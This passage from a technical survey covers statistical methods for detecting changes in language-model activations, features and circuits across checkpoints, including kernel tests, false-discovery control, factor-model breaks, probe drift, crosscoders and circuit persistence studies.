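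*Two-sample testing of high-dimensional linear regression coefficients via complementary sketching* (Gao and Wang, 2020) assumes instead that only the change is sparse. The method takes weighted sums of the observations from both periods, with weights chosen so that whatever the two sets of coefficients have in common cancels out. There are n₁ + n₂ − p such sums, so the method requires more observations in total than coefficients. The 2,000 prompts in the opening example are too few. With 2,500 prompts per checkpoint there would be 904 sums, equivalent by Gao and Wang's formula to only about 226 ordinary observations.

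A later paper on unknown break dates, *Sparse change detection in high-dimensional linear regression* (Gao and Wang, 2022), keeps the same requirement. Gao and Wang point out that if the coefficients are dense both before and after the break, nobody can estimate the change with fewer observations than coefficients.

### Kernel two-sample tests

The methods so far look for a change in an average or in a regression. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions. It relies on a kernel k(x, y), a measure of similarity that falls as two points move apart, such as exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²), where the analyst chooses the bandwidth γ. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard estimate, which in words is

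MMD² = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between them

Suppose the old activations are 0 and 1, the new ones are 3 and 4, and γ is 2. The similarity is 0.78 within each sample and averages 0.15 between them, so MMD² is 0.78 + 0.78 − 0.30 = 1.26. To get a critical value, the analyst shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and recalculates the statistic each time. If both checkpoints process the same prompts, the analyst should swap the labels within each pair instead of shuffling them across all the activations.

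With a suitable kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. Given enough data, the test can therefore detect a change in the spread or shape of the activations as well as in their average. But the amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions, as Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) showed in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*. Earlier experiments had suggested otherwise, partly because some of them shifted the average in every coordinate, so the total change grew with the number of dimensions. Reddi and colleagues kept the total change fixed by shifting only one coordinate, and power fell steadily as dimensions were added.

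For example, if there are 4,096 dimensions and every activation has a variance of 1, the squared distance between two prompts from the same checkpoint averages 8,192, with a standard deviation of 181. If an update shifts one activation by its standard deviation, the average squared distance between old and new prompts rises only to 8,193. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the problem may be less severe in practice.

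Nearest-neighbour tests also use distances. In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) count how many points in a reference sample have another reference point, rather than a point from the second sample, as their nearest neighbour. About half should if the two samples are the same size and come from the same distribution. They used the test to detect hallucinations by comparing language models' activations for a prompt with those for the response. It was competitive with kernel methods.

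### Score-based detection

Another approach starts from a fitted model and tests whether later observations would shift its parameters in a new direction. *Score-Based Change Detection for Gradient-Based Learning Machines* (Liu, Salmon and Harchaoui, 2021) presents such a test for any model that software can differentiate. The score is the gradient of the log-likelihood, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the fit. At the best-fitting parameters, the scores of all the observations add up to zero. If the true parameters never changed, the scores after any date τ should also add up to roughly zero. Nyblom and Hansen's test uses the same kind of partial sum.

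The statistic for a given date is

R(τ) = S′ I⁻¹ S

where S is the sum of the scores after τ. The information matrix I measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around the fit, with an adjustment for having estimated the parameters from the same data. It gives the variance that S would have without a break.

Suppose the model is a single mean with an error variance of 1, and the observations are 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3. The fitted mean is 2, so the scores are −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1. The last three add up to 3, the adjusted information is 1.5, and R is 3²/1.5 = 6. If the date of the change is known, this is above the 5% critical value of 3.84. If the date is unknown, Liu and colleagues take the largest R over all dates and divide the 5% by the number of observations. This Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false alarm. It raises the critical value to 6.96, so an R of 6 is no longer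 significant.

This "linear" test uses all the parameters together, so noise from thousands of stable ones can hide a change in a few. Liu and colleagues therefore add a scan test, which calculates R for small groups of parameters. The threshold is stricter for group sizes with more possible groups. Trying every group would take far too long, so they rank the parameters by their individual statistics and combine the highest-ranked ones. Their full method, auto-test, runs both tests and splits the false-alarm rate between them.

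On simulated data from a linear model with 101 parameters, auto-test was about as powerful as the best alternative, whether one parameter or 20 had changed. The Bonferroni thresholds were very conservative, with false-alarm rates far below 5%, while bootstrap thresholds gave about 6.5%.

Liu and colleagues also joined subtitles from pairs of television seasons and tested for a change in rudeness. *Friends* and *Modern Family* counted as polite, and *The Sopranos* and *Deadwood* as rude. Both tests detected all 32 changes between polite and rude. On the 32 sequences without such a change, the linear test raised 27 false alarms and the scan test 11. Many of these alarms reflected real differences in the text, because two polite shows differ in their topics and characters. But only 24 of the 32 sequences joined different seasons, so the linear test must have raised at least three alarms on a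 season joined to itself.

The theory assumes that the information matrix has an inverse and that training has reached the exact optimum. Large networks meet neither condition. Suppose a network computes y = a × b × x. The weights a = 2 and b = 3 give the same output as a = 1 and b = 6, so the data cannot determine them separately, and the information matrix is singular. Networks contain many such redundancies. The matrix for a model with 8 billion weights would also have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Liu and colleagues solve for I⁻¹S iteratively instead of inverting the matrix, but even in a network with about 1,000 parameters, the matrix was so close to singular that their procedure usually reached its step limit.

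Stopping training early causes false alarms. For example, the single-mean model might have 1,000 observations before the candidate date and 1,000 after it. If training stops when the mean is 0.1 too low, the later scores add up to about 100 instead of zero. The adjusted information is 500, so R is about 100²/500 = 20 even though nothing has changed.

The test is more realistic for a probe's coefficients than for the network's weights, because a logistic probe on 20 projected activations has a single optimum that software can reach almost exactly. Another option is to reduce each observation to one number. *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen, 2020) saves a copy of a network during training, measures its loss on later data, and tests for a change in the mean or variance of those losses. The number of weights then doesn't matter,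 but the method cannot detect a change that leaves the distribution of losses the same.

### Testing thousands of features

Researchers often test each SAE feature separately, which avoids large covariance matrices but produces many false positives if the tests are uncorrected. With a dictionary of 16,384 features, tests at the 5% level will flag about 819 of them when nothing has changed. A Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. The smallest change that a test has an 80% chance of detecting then rises from 2.8 standard errors to about 5.5.

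A researcher who can tolerate a few mistakes may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged features that have not really changed. The standard procedure, published by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg in 1995, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/m) × q

and flags the first i features. Suppose 200 of the 16,384 features have changed so much that their p-values are almost zero. With q = 10%, the procedure flags about 222 features, of which 22 are false. Testing each feature at 5% would flag about 1,009, of which 809 are false.

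This guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain sense. Tests on SAE features may meet neither condition, because several features can respond to nearly the same concept, and one can take over when another weakens. A version that is valid under any dependence divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 10.3 here, so it loses much of the benefit. Even when the average rate is correct, dependence makes false flags cluster. If 100 features are near-copies of one another, an unlucky sample of prompts can flag them all, and a researcher may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

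Permutation preserves this dependence. The researcher repeatedly swaps the old and new results for whole prompts, keeping all the features of a prompt together, and records the largest statistic across features each time. A feature whose real statistic exceeds 95% of these maxima is significant after correction for all 16,384 tests. Permutation also helps with rare features because it doesn't assume that averages are normally distributed, and the average of a feature active on three prompts out of 1,000 is not. None of these corrections solves the problem with exact nulls, so each test still needs a tolerance.

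### Omnibus and targeted tests

A targeted test, which checks for one particular change, can be much more sensitive than an omnibus test, which checks for any change. Suppose again that there are 1,000 separate prompts per checkpoint and 4,096 independent activations with a variance of 1. If the mean shifts by 0.125 standard deviations, a t-test along the direction of the shift has an 80% chance of detecting it. For the same chance, a test of all 4,096 dimensions needs a shift of about 0.68 standard deviations, even if the analyst knows the covariance matrix exactly. The targeted test remains more sensitive if its direction is within about 79° of the shift. But unrelated directions in this space are typically about 89° apart, so a targeted test aimed at the wrong concept will almost certainly miss the change.

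An omnibus test has the opposite weakness, since it also detects harmless changes, such as a rotation that preserves all the encoded information. The size of a general shift may not even indicate how much damage it does. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated text on output from several language models, and used three standard distances to measure how far each model's text was from ChatGPT's in an embedding space. The detectors tended to lose less accuracy on text that was further away, and this negative correlation held for all three distances. The distances are closely related and the samples were small, so this is limited evidence that distance is misleading in general, but it is still a good reason not to discard a probe only because an omnibus test has rejected the null hypothesis.

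An engineer can run both kinds of test by splitting the false-alarm rate between them, for example 4% for the probe's direction and 1% for everything else. A rejection by the targeted test is directly relevant to the finding, while a rejection by the omnibus test alone is a reason to look for other changes.

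## Telling a rotated feature from a new one

When activations change after an update, an engineer needs to know whether an old feature has moved or a new one has appeared. If the model now represents harmfulness along a different direction, refitting the harmfulness probe will make it work again. But if the model has learned a new concept, no existing probe was trained to detect it. Economists have a similar problem with factor models, which explain many economic series by a few hidden causes.

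### Breaks in factor models

A factor model describes N series at time t as

xₜ = Λfₜ + eₜ

For example, x could list employment in 100 industries, while f contains r hidden factors, such as the general state of the economy. Λ is an N × r table of loadings, which measure how strongly each series responds to each factor, and e is noise. Economists observe only x and usually estimate the factors by principal components.

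The data cannot determine loadings and factors separately, because for any invertible matrix H

Λf = (ΛH⁻¹)(Hf)

With one factor, doubling the factor and halving every loading gives the same series. Economists usually remove this ambiguity by fixing the factors' variance at 1. Koo, Wong and Zhong (2023), in *Disentangling Structural Breaks in Factor Models for Macroeconomic Data*, point out that this convention can mislead. If the economy's common fluctuations halve in size, the estimated loadings also halve, as if every industry had started to respond less.

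Ignoring a break can also create extra factors. Suppose one factor drives the first 50 industries before the break and the other 50 afterwards. A model with constant loadings then needs two factors, one active only before the break and one active only after it. Economists call these pseudo-factors. *Testing for structural breaks in dynamic factor models* (Breitung and Eickmeier, 2011) developed tests for breaks in the loadings of individual series. An earlier version of the paper showed that breaks can severely inflate the number of factors that the standard criteria select.

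Testing all the loadings together is harder, because 100 series and five factors have 500 loadings. Two later tests use the estimated factors instead. *Detecting big structural breaks in large factor models* (Chen, Dolado and Gonzalo, 2014) regresses one estimated factor on the others and tests for a break in the coefficients. The estimated factors are uncorrelated over the whole sample by construction, but a break can make them positively correlated in one period and negatively correlated in the other. *Tests for Parameter Instability in Dynamic Factor Models* (Han and Inoue, 2013) tests whether all loadings are constant by comparing the estimated factors' variances and covariances before and after the break, and five factors have only 15 of these. All these tests can also reject constant loadings when only the factors' variance has changed.

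*Taxonomy and Estimation of Multiple Breakpoints in High-Dimensional Factor Models* (Duan, Bai and Han, 2025) separates the possibilities by counting the factors needed before the break, after it, and for both periods together. The break is "singular" if the combined period needs more factors than at least one of the separate periods, and "rotational" if all three numbers are equal.

| Change | Factors before | Factors after | Factors for both | Type |
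|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every loading doubles | 1 | 1 | 1 | Rotational |
| The factor moves to other industries | 1 | 1 | 2 | Singular |
| A second factor appears | 1 | 2 | 2 | Singular |

Singular breaks are easier to date than rotational ones. In the second row, one pseudo-factor is always zero before the break, so the determinant of the factors' covariance matrix is zero for that period. If the candidate date is one month too late, the pre-break period includes a month when that pseudo-factor is active, and the determinant becomes positive. Duan and colleagues choose the dates that minimize a sum of log-determinants, and a logarithm is very sensitive to changes near zero. In large samples, their method almost always finds the exact date of a singular break, while its error for a rotational break stays bounded. Bai, Duan and Han (2022), in *The likelihood ratio test for structural changes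 in factor models*, use the same property to build a more powerful test than Han and Inoue's. Minimizing squared residuals cannot date a rotational break, because one set of loadings fits both periods equally well. *Quasi-maximum likelihood estimation of break point in high-dimensional factor models* (2021) notes that earlier work excluded such breaks for this reason.

Both kinds of change can happen at once, so Koo and colleagues split the new loadings into two parts:

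Λ₂ = Λ₁Z + W

The r × r matrix Z captures stretching or twisting within the old factor space, and W is what remains after regressing the new loadings on the old ones. Koo and colleagues test Z and W separately, and each test is valid whether or not the other part has changed. They applied the tests to 124 quarterly American series around the Great Moderation, when the economy became much less volatile in the 1980s. The loadings changed, but the total variance of the factors also fell by more than 60%. A test that held the variance fixed would have attributed that fall to the loadings.

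### Applying factor models to activations

In a network, the series are the units of a layer, the observations are prompts, the factors are features and the loadings are the features' directions. Suppose harmfulness lies along the unit vector d₁ in the old model and along the unit vector d₂, 60 degrees away, in the new one. Koo and colleagues' formula gives Z = cos 60° = 0.5 and W = d₂ − 0.5d₁, which has a length of 0.87. A model of both checkpoints together needs two factors, so an economist would classify this as a singular break, although an interpretability researcher would say the feature had rotated. The factor counts would be the same if harmfulness had disappeared and an unrelated feature had replaced it.

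Researchers can tell a rotated feature from a new one by running the same prompts through both checkpoints. If the prompts that score high along direction d₁ in the old model also score high along direction d₂ in the new one, the feature has probably rotated. If the two sets of scores are unrelated, d₂ represents something else.

Factor models also assume that a few factors drive many series. Researchers who use SAEs instead assume that a layer with 4,096 units represents many more than 4,096 features. The covariance of the activations cannot determine that many directions, so the econometric tests suit a layer's few strongest components better than individual SAE features.

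### How much a frozen probe loses

Suppose the noise in the activations is equal in all directions, with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts are 3 apart along d₁. A probe on d₁ then has an AUC of 0.98. If the feature rotates by an angle θ, the separation along d₁ shrinks to 3 cos θ. At 60 degrees the separation is 1.5, and the AUC of a probe frozen on d₁ falls to 0.86. A probe refitted on the new checkpoint still reaches 0.98, given enough data.

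| Turn | Separation for frozen probe | AUC, frozen | AUC, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 30° | 2.6 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 60° | 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The damage at a fixed threshold can be worse than the AUC suggests. If harmless prompts have an average score of 0 on both checkpoints and the threshold is 1.5, the probe originally catches 93% of harmful prompts and raises false alarms on 7% of harmless ones. After a 60-degree rotation, it catches only 50% of harmful prompts, with the same false-alarm rate.

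Noise in real activations varies by direction, so a refitted probe can also lose accuracy. If the feature turns by 60 degrees towards a direction where the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the best linear probe has a separation of 1.98 and an AUC of 0.92.

Comparing three AUCs on held-out prompts helps to distinguish the possible changes:

| What happened | Old probe, old model | Old probe, new model | Refitted probe, new model |
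|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | High | High | High |
| Feature turned | High | Low | High |
| Feature lost | High | Low | Low |
| Feature is new | Low | Low | High |

The case in the last row is the hardest to establish. A probe can often detect a property that the model represents but never uses, so a high AUC on the old model does not prove that the new behaviour existed there in any form. A low AUC may just mean that the researcher had too few prompts.

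### Aligning two sets of activations

Comparing whole layers does not require a label for any particular property. Let A and B contain the activations of the old and new checkpoints on the same n prompts, with one row per prompt and the column averages subtracted. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings them closest together:

minimize ‖AQ − B‖²

The best Q is UV′, where USV′ is the singular value decomposition of A′B, with U and V orthogonal and S diagonal. A small remaining distance means the two checkpoints arrange the prompts in nearly the same way relative to one another. An engineer can also repair an old probe by turning its coefficients by Q.

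Procrustes alignment removes the rotation that breaks a frozen probe. If an update rotated the whole space and turned a feature's direction by 90 degrees, the distance after alignment could be zero even though the frozen probe did no better than chance. The researcher should therefore also report the angle by which Q turns the probe's direction.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks in 2019, avoids computing a rotation. The researcher takes the dot product of every pair of prompts' activations on the old checkpoint, giving a table K, and does the same on the new checkpoint, giving L. The linear version is

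CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

It equals 1 if the tables are proportional. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number leaves it unchanged.

Strong features dominate CKA. Suppose a layer has one feature with a variance of 100 and another with a variance of 1, and an update replaces the weak feature with an unrelated one of equal strength. CKA is then 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, even if the weak feature encoded harmfulness. Procrustes alignment has a similar weakness, because it minimizes squared distance.

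Both measures also overstate similarity when there are fewer prompts than dimensions. For 450 prompts and two unrelated sets of 4,096 independent random activations, CKA is about 0.90, and Procrustes alignment can account for roughly 95% of the variation. The remedy for Procrustes is to fit Q on some prompts and measure the distance on others. Some versions of CKA correct the bias.

### Crosscoders

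A crosscoder compares two models feature by feature. It is an SAE with one dictionary for both models, but each dictionary entry has a separate direction in each model. Lindsey and colleagues introduced this use of it in 2024. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe how it works:

1. Run the same text through the base model and the chat model, and record the activations at one layer of each.
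2. Pass both activations to an encoder, which returns one list of strengths, fⱼ. Most are zero.
3. Reconstruct the base activation by adding up fⱼ × dⱼ(base), and the chat activation by adding up fⱼ × dⱼ(chat), with a constant vector for each model.
4. Train the encoder and both sets of directions to make the reconstructions accurate while using few entries.

The directions d are called decoder vectors. If only the chat model has a feature, the crosscoder has no use for a base vector, whose length should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths:

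Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖)]

Minder and colleagues call an entry "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and "base-only" if it is at most 0.1. A feature that has merely rotated by 60 degrees should have two vectors of equal length, with a Δ of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.5 between them. A crosscoder can therefore separate a rotated feature from a new one in principle.

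The original training method produced many false chat-only entries because it penalized each entry in proportion to its strength multiplied by the summed lengths of its two vectors. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model and 0.2 to the base model. A penalty of 0.4 per unit of length shortens each fitted vector by 0.2, to 0.8 and 0. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, an error Minder and colleagues call "complete shrinkage".

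The other error, "latent decoupling", occurs when different entries represent the same concept in the two models. One shared entry with two vectors of length 1 incurs a penalty of 2, the same total as a base-only entry and a chat-only entry with one vector of length 1 each. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared entry, and the researchers found pairs of supposedly exclusive entries with identical directions.

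To detect these errors, they measured how well each chat-only entry explained the base model's activations. They found the number β by which to multiply the entry's contribution to best fit the base model's activations, found a second β for the chat model's activations, and divided the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the entry is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. They calculated one ratio for the part of the activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed, to detect decoupling, and another for the part it had missed, to detect shrinkage.

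Minder and colleagues tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. The original method labelled 3,176 entries chat-only, but most failed the check. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length. It keeps only the strongest entries, a fixed average of 100 per token, so two entries for one concept take up two places. Most of its chat-only entries passed the check. At every threshold the researchers used, more of its 3,176 entries with the highest Δ were specific to the chat model than with the original method.

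The new crosscoder's entries also explained more of the chat model's behaviour. The researchers added selected entries to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. Near the start of the response, the half of the 3,176 entries with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. With the original crosscoder, the high-Δ half did no better than the low-Δ half. Many of the new entries were easy to interpret, including one that activated on questions about the model's own feelings and another that activated on false statements by the user.

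Over whole responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about chat behaviour as the part it captured. Minder and colleagues also could not distinguish a new feature from an old one that had begun to respond to different prompts, because each crosscoder entry has a single strength for both models.

### Finding small changes

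A crosscoder can also miss a real change if it is small. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the limited dictionary entries go to frequent features that both models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *Delta-Crosscoder* for models fine-tuned on a narrow topic. They reserved 80% of the dictionary for entries that differ between the models, and added a training term that rewards those entries for predicting the difference between the two models' activations. They also included responses written by each model in the training data, because differences caused by fine-tuning are more likely to appear there than in ordinary web text.

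The researchers tested the method on ten models with known changes. One had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes, and another gave hints about the word "gold" without revealing it. For each model, they took the three entries whose vector lengths differed most and checked whether adding or subtracting each entry's direction changed behaviour as expected. In all ten models, at least one entry passed. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded in six. Two BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in four each by the researchers' count, although they list five for one of them.

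Kassem and colleagues call this a false-positive rate of 0%, but they counted models in which a method found nothing useful, which are misses. Their method did produce false positives by the usual definition, since they report that in most cases only the top entry of the three affected the behaviour.

They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model's share of the two vectors' combined length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no entry stood out. This is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models give identical activations for every text. A better test would compare the original model with a harmless fine-tune, as Kaplan did.

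Even an entry that passes may not be a new feature. When the researchers added the cake direction to the base model, it also began to endorse the false baking advice. So the base model's later layers could already respond to this direction, and fine-tuning may mainly have taught the earlier layers to activate it.

### Following features through training

With more than two checkpoints, researchers have to decide what counts as the same feature from one checkpoint to the next. Separately trained SAEs number their entries arbitrarily, so entry 500 at one checkpoint is unrelated to entry 500 at another. SAE-Track, a method by Xu and colleagues, trains an SAE on one checkpoint and then fine-tunes it on each subsequent one. An entry can then follow a feature as its direction rotates, but the entry could also drift gradually from one meaning to another.

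Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that SAE-Track is poorly suited to detecting new features because each dictionary inherits its entries from the previous one. They instead trained one SAE on activations pooled from all checkpoints and kept it fixed, so each entry's direction stays the same and only the strength of its response can change. They followed a small Qwen2.5 model through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on maths problems, using 13 checkpoints and a dictionary of 12,288 entries.

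Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change at layer 27, near the output, was more than four times the largest change at layer 6. The features that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting, while features for the objects and units in a problem weakened. By the last checkpoint, the Jaccard index between the active features and the original ones was 0.716, which means that two sets of 100 features would share about 83.

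Du and colleagues then added the strengthened directions to the original model. The proportion of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 19%, close to the 17.5% reached with reinforcement learning. When format was ignored, accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 33%, with wide margins of error. These features therefore seem to explain much more of how the model learned to present its answers than of how it solves problems.

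The researchers describe the changes as gradual, but their checkpoints are too far apart to establish this. They saved a checkpoint only every 50 steps, and about 86% of the total strengthening took place in the first 50, so most of it could have happened at a single step.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used an SAE trained only on the original model, Gemma 3 1B. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies on four tasks, including logical inference, maths and refusing harmful requests. The average cosine between a token's activations before and after fine-tuning never fell below 0.96. But the cosine between the two lists of SAE feature strengths fell much further, especially in late layers. For the logical inference task, the figures were:

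| Layer | Cosine of activations | Cosine of SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Two activations of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 differ by a vector 28% as long as either of them. A weak feature can therefore change completely even when the cosine is this high.

The SAE may also exaggerate small changes, because this type sets a feature to zero whenever its input is below a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a fall from 1.05 to 0.95 switches the feature off. A researcher could measure this effect by adding random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning change to the original activations. If the noise lowered the SAE cosine as much as fine-tuning did, the drop would be little evidence of anything specific to fine-tuning.

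### What a fixed dictionary cannot see

A fixed dictionary can misdescribe a feature that rotates. Suppose a feature of strength 10 rotates by 60 degrees. The old entry receives 5, so the feature appears to have weakened by half. The rest of the signal, a vector of length 8.7, either goes to other entries or remains unexplained. If it goes to other entries, several apparently unrelated features will seem to grow stronger. Chopra found that fine-tuning disrupted features with no obvious connection to the task, and rotation could have caused some of these changes.

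Features that the dictionary never learned are harder still to detect. An SAE trained only on the original model had no examples of features that appeared later. Pooling the checkpoints helps, but a feature that appears only in the last of 13 is present in at most a thirteenth of the data, and the SAE may leave it out in favor of more common ones. Even over the whole run, Du and colleagues' SAE left 52% to 54% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and a new feature could lie entirely in that unexplained part. They announced a synthetic benchmark with features known to be new but reported no results from it, so whether their method can find one remains untested.

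They also took their main measurements at the last token of each prompt, before the model began to answer, so they would miss a feature that becomes active only while the model works through a problem.

The researcher can test the part of the activations that the SAE doesn't explain by subtracting its reconstruction from each activation and comparing the remainders on the two checkpoints, prompt by prompt. A consistent difference could come from a rotated feature, a new one or a poor fit to the new checkpoint. Training a second SAE on the remainders, or a crosscoder on both models, could then help identify the cause.

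## Circuits across pretraining and fine-tuning

Several research teams have followed known circuits through pretraining or fine-tuning. They often found that the attention heads in a circuit changed while the steps of the computation stayed much the same. But few compared these changes with the variation between repeated extractions from the same weights, which can be large.

### Heads that change roles during pretraining

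In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) extracted circuits at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. One of their four tasks was indirect object identification, where the model should prefer "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

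Models rarely got much worse at a task after learning it, but individual attention heads often lost their roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, one "name-mover" head, which attends to the right name and copies it, took on this role after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly lost it at about 30 billion. Towards the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday" also stopped doing this, just as a head six layers later got better at it.

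To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers first worked out the circuit in the fully trained model. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, pass this on to the name movers, which then copy "Mary". Copy-suppression heads also lower the score of the repeated name. For each step, the researchers measured

share = effect of disabling the heads of the expected type / effect of disabling every head that could contribute

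They chose the heads separately at each checkpoint, so the share could stay high even when one name mover replaced another. After the circuit formed, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy-suppression heads. None of the shares shifted dramatically when heads changed roles.

This is fairly good evidence that the steps persist, although with a share of 50%, much of the remaining computation could change. The researchers also counted only heads whose removal hurt performance, which tends to raise the share. The results come from a single training run for each model size.

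Their comparison of circuit membership is harder to interpret. They calculated the Jaccard index between each checkpoint's circuit components and those of earlier checkpoints, and found it steadier in larger models. But circuit size could vary between checkpoints, and this alone can lower the index. If one circuit has 50 components and the next has the same 50 plus another 50, the index is 0.5 even though no component was dropped. The researchers also averaged each value with the previous one, so a sudden drop would first appear at half its true size. Extracting two circuits from the same checkpoint with different prompts would show how much of the fluctuation comes from the method.

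Attention heads can also change roles during training. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training. The outputs of function-vector heads represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as translating into French.

### A switch of training data

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tracked a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights through 17,600 training steps on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and then 8,000 steps on OpenWebText, another such collection. To find induction heads, Xu used random sequences in which a token A was followed by B and later appeared again. A head qualified if its attention from the second A to B was at least 50 times what an even spread would give, or about 20% of its attention in sequences of 256 tokens.

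The same five heads qualified at the end of both phases, so the Jaccard index was 1. Their attention to B also stayed roughly constant throughout the second phase. Xu cautions that both collections are English web text, that the second phase was short, and that the model was already well trained when the data changed.

The measurements across the switch, however, covered only where heads attended and how varied their outputs were. At the end of the FineWeb phase, Xu disabled six heads, including three of the five, and accuracy on the sequences fell from 16.1% to 0.85%. Disabling random heads in the same layers reduced it only to 10.6%. Repeating this test after the switch would have shown whether the heads still affected accuracy as much.

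Another of Xu's experiments did repeat such a test. Xu trained a 51-million-weight model six times on short children's stories, with occasional passages that gave a secret code and later asked for it. In the first run, four heads in the first layer did most of the retrieval. Xu disabled the same four heads at three checkpoints:

| Training step | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, four heads disabled |
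|---|---|---|
| 800 | 98% | 40% |
| 4,000 | 84% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 17% |

At the first two checkpoints, Xu also disabled four other heads in the same layer, and accuracy stayed the same. The experiment is close to a proper break test because it measures the effect of the same components again. The original four heads remained essential, but the accuracy lost by disabling them grew from 59 to 82 percentage points. With 2,000 test prompts, sampling error is unlikely to explain much of that increase.

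The method picked out different heads in the other five runs, all of them in the last three layers. But it missed some important ones. In the second run, disabling the four heads it had picked out cut accuracy from 53% to 27%, while disabling the four it had picked out in the first run cut accuracy to 25%. The method can therefore produce completely different lists of heads for two networks that share important parts.

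### Entity tracking after fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B tracks objects. A typical prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 attention heads. Some locate the correct object in the text and pass on its position, and others use that position to retrieve the object.

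The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama. They replaced the outputs of all the other heads with their average outputs and measured accuracy on 500 prompts.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Original 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
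| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of 72 heads had an accuracy of 0% or 1%, so not just any 72 heads would do. This comparison does not measure how much faithfulness would vary between samples of prompts. As a rough estimate, the gap between the accuracies of the circuit and the full model would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points if the two were independent. Vicuna's 2-point gap could therefore be chance, but the gaps of 9 and 10 points in the arithmetic models almost certainly are not. The true standard errors are probably smaller, because both accuracies come from the same prompts.

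The original finding still held after fine-tuning on conversations but was incomplete after fine-tuning on arithmetic. Goat's accuracy was 16 points higher than Llama's, but the original heads alone improved by only 7 points. The new circuits that Prakash and colleagues extracted from Goat and FLoat each had 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72.

They also copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the original Llama while both processed the same prompt. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. The original model's later layers could evidently use these activations, so fine-tuning had probably not rotated their directions much. In further tests, repeated on ten samples of 500 prompts, each group of heads had the same role in all four models.

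This supports the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. However, the researchers studied only one task and three fine-tuned versions of one model, and they caution that other tasks and models may differ.

### Arithmetic and the level of comparison

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that earlier studies reached this conclusion because they chose tasks that the models could already do or fine-tuned them on general data. They instead fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of maths problem that it mostly got wrong. On one task, continuing number sequences, accuracy rose from 16% to as much as 93% with ordinary LoRA. They extracted a new circuit at the start and at ten later checkpoints, keeping 5% of the connections each time, and calculated

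change rate = average number of changes between neighbouring checkpoints / number in the first circuit

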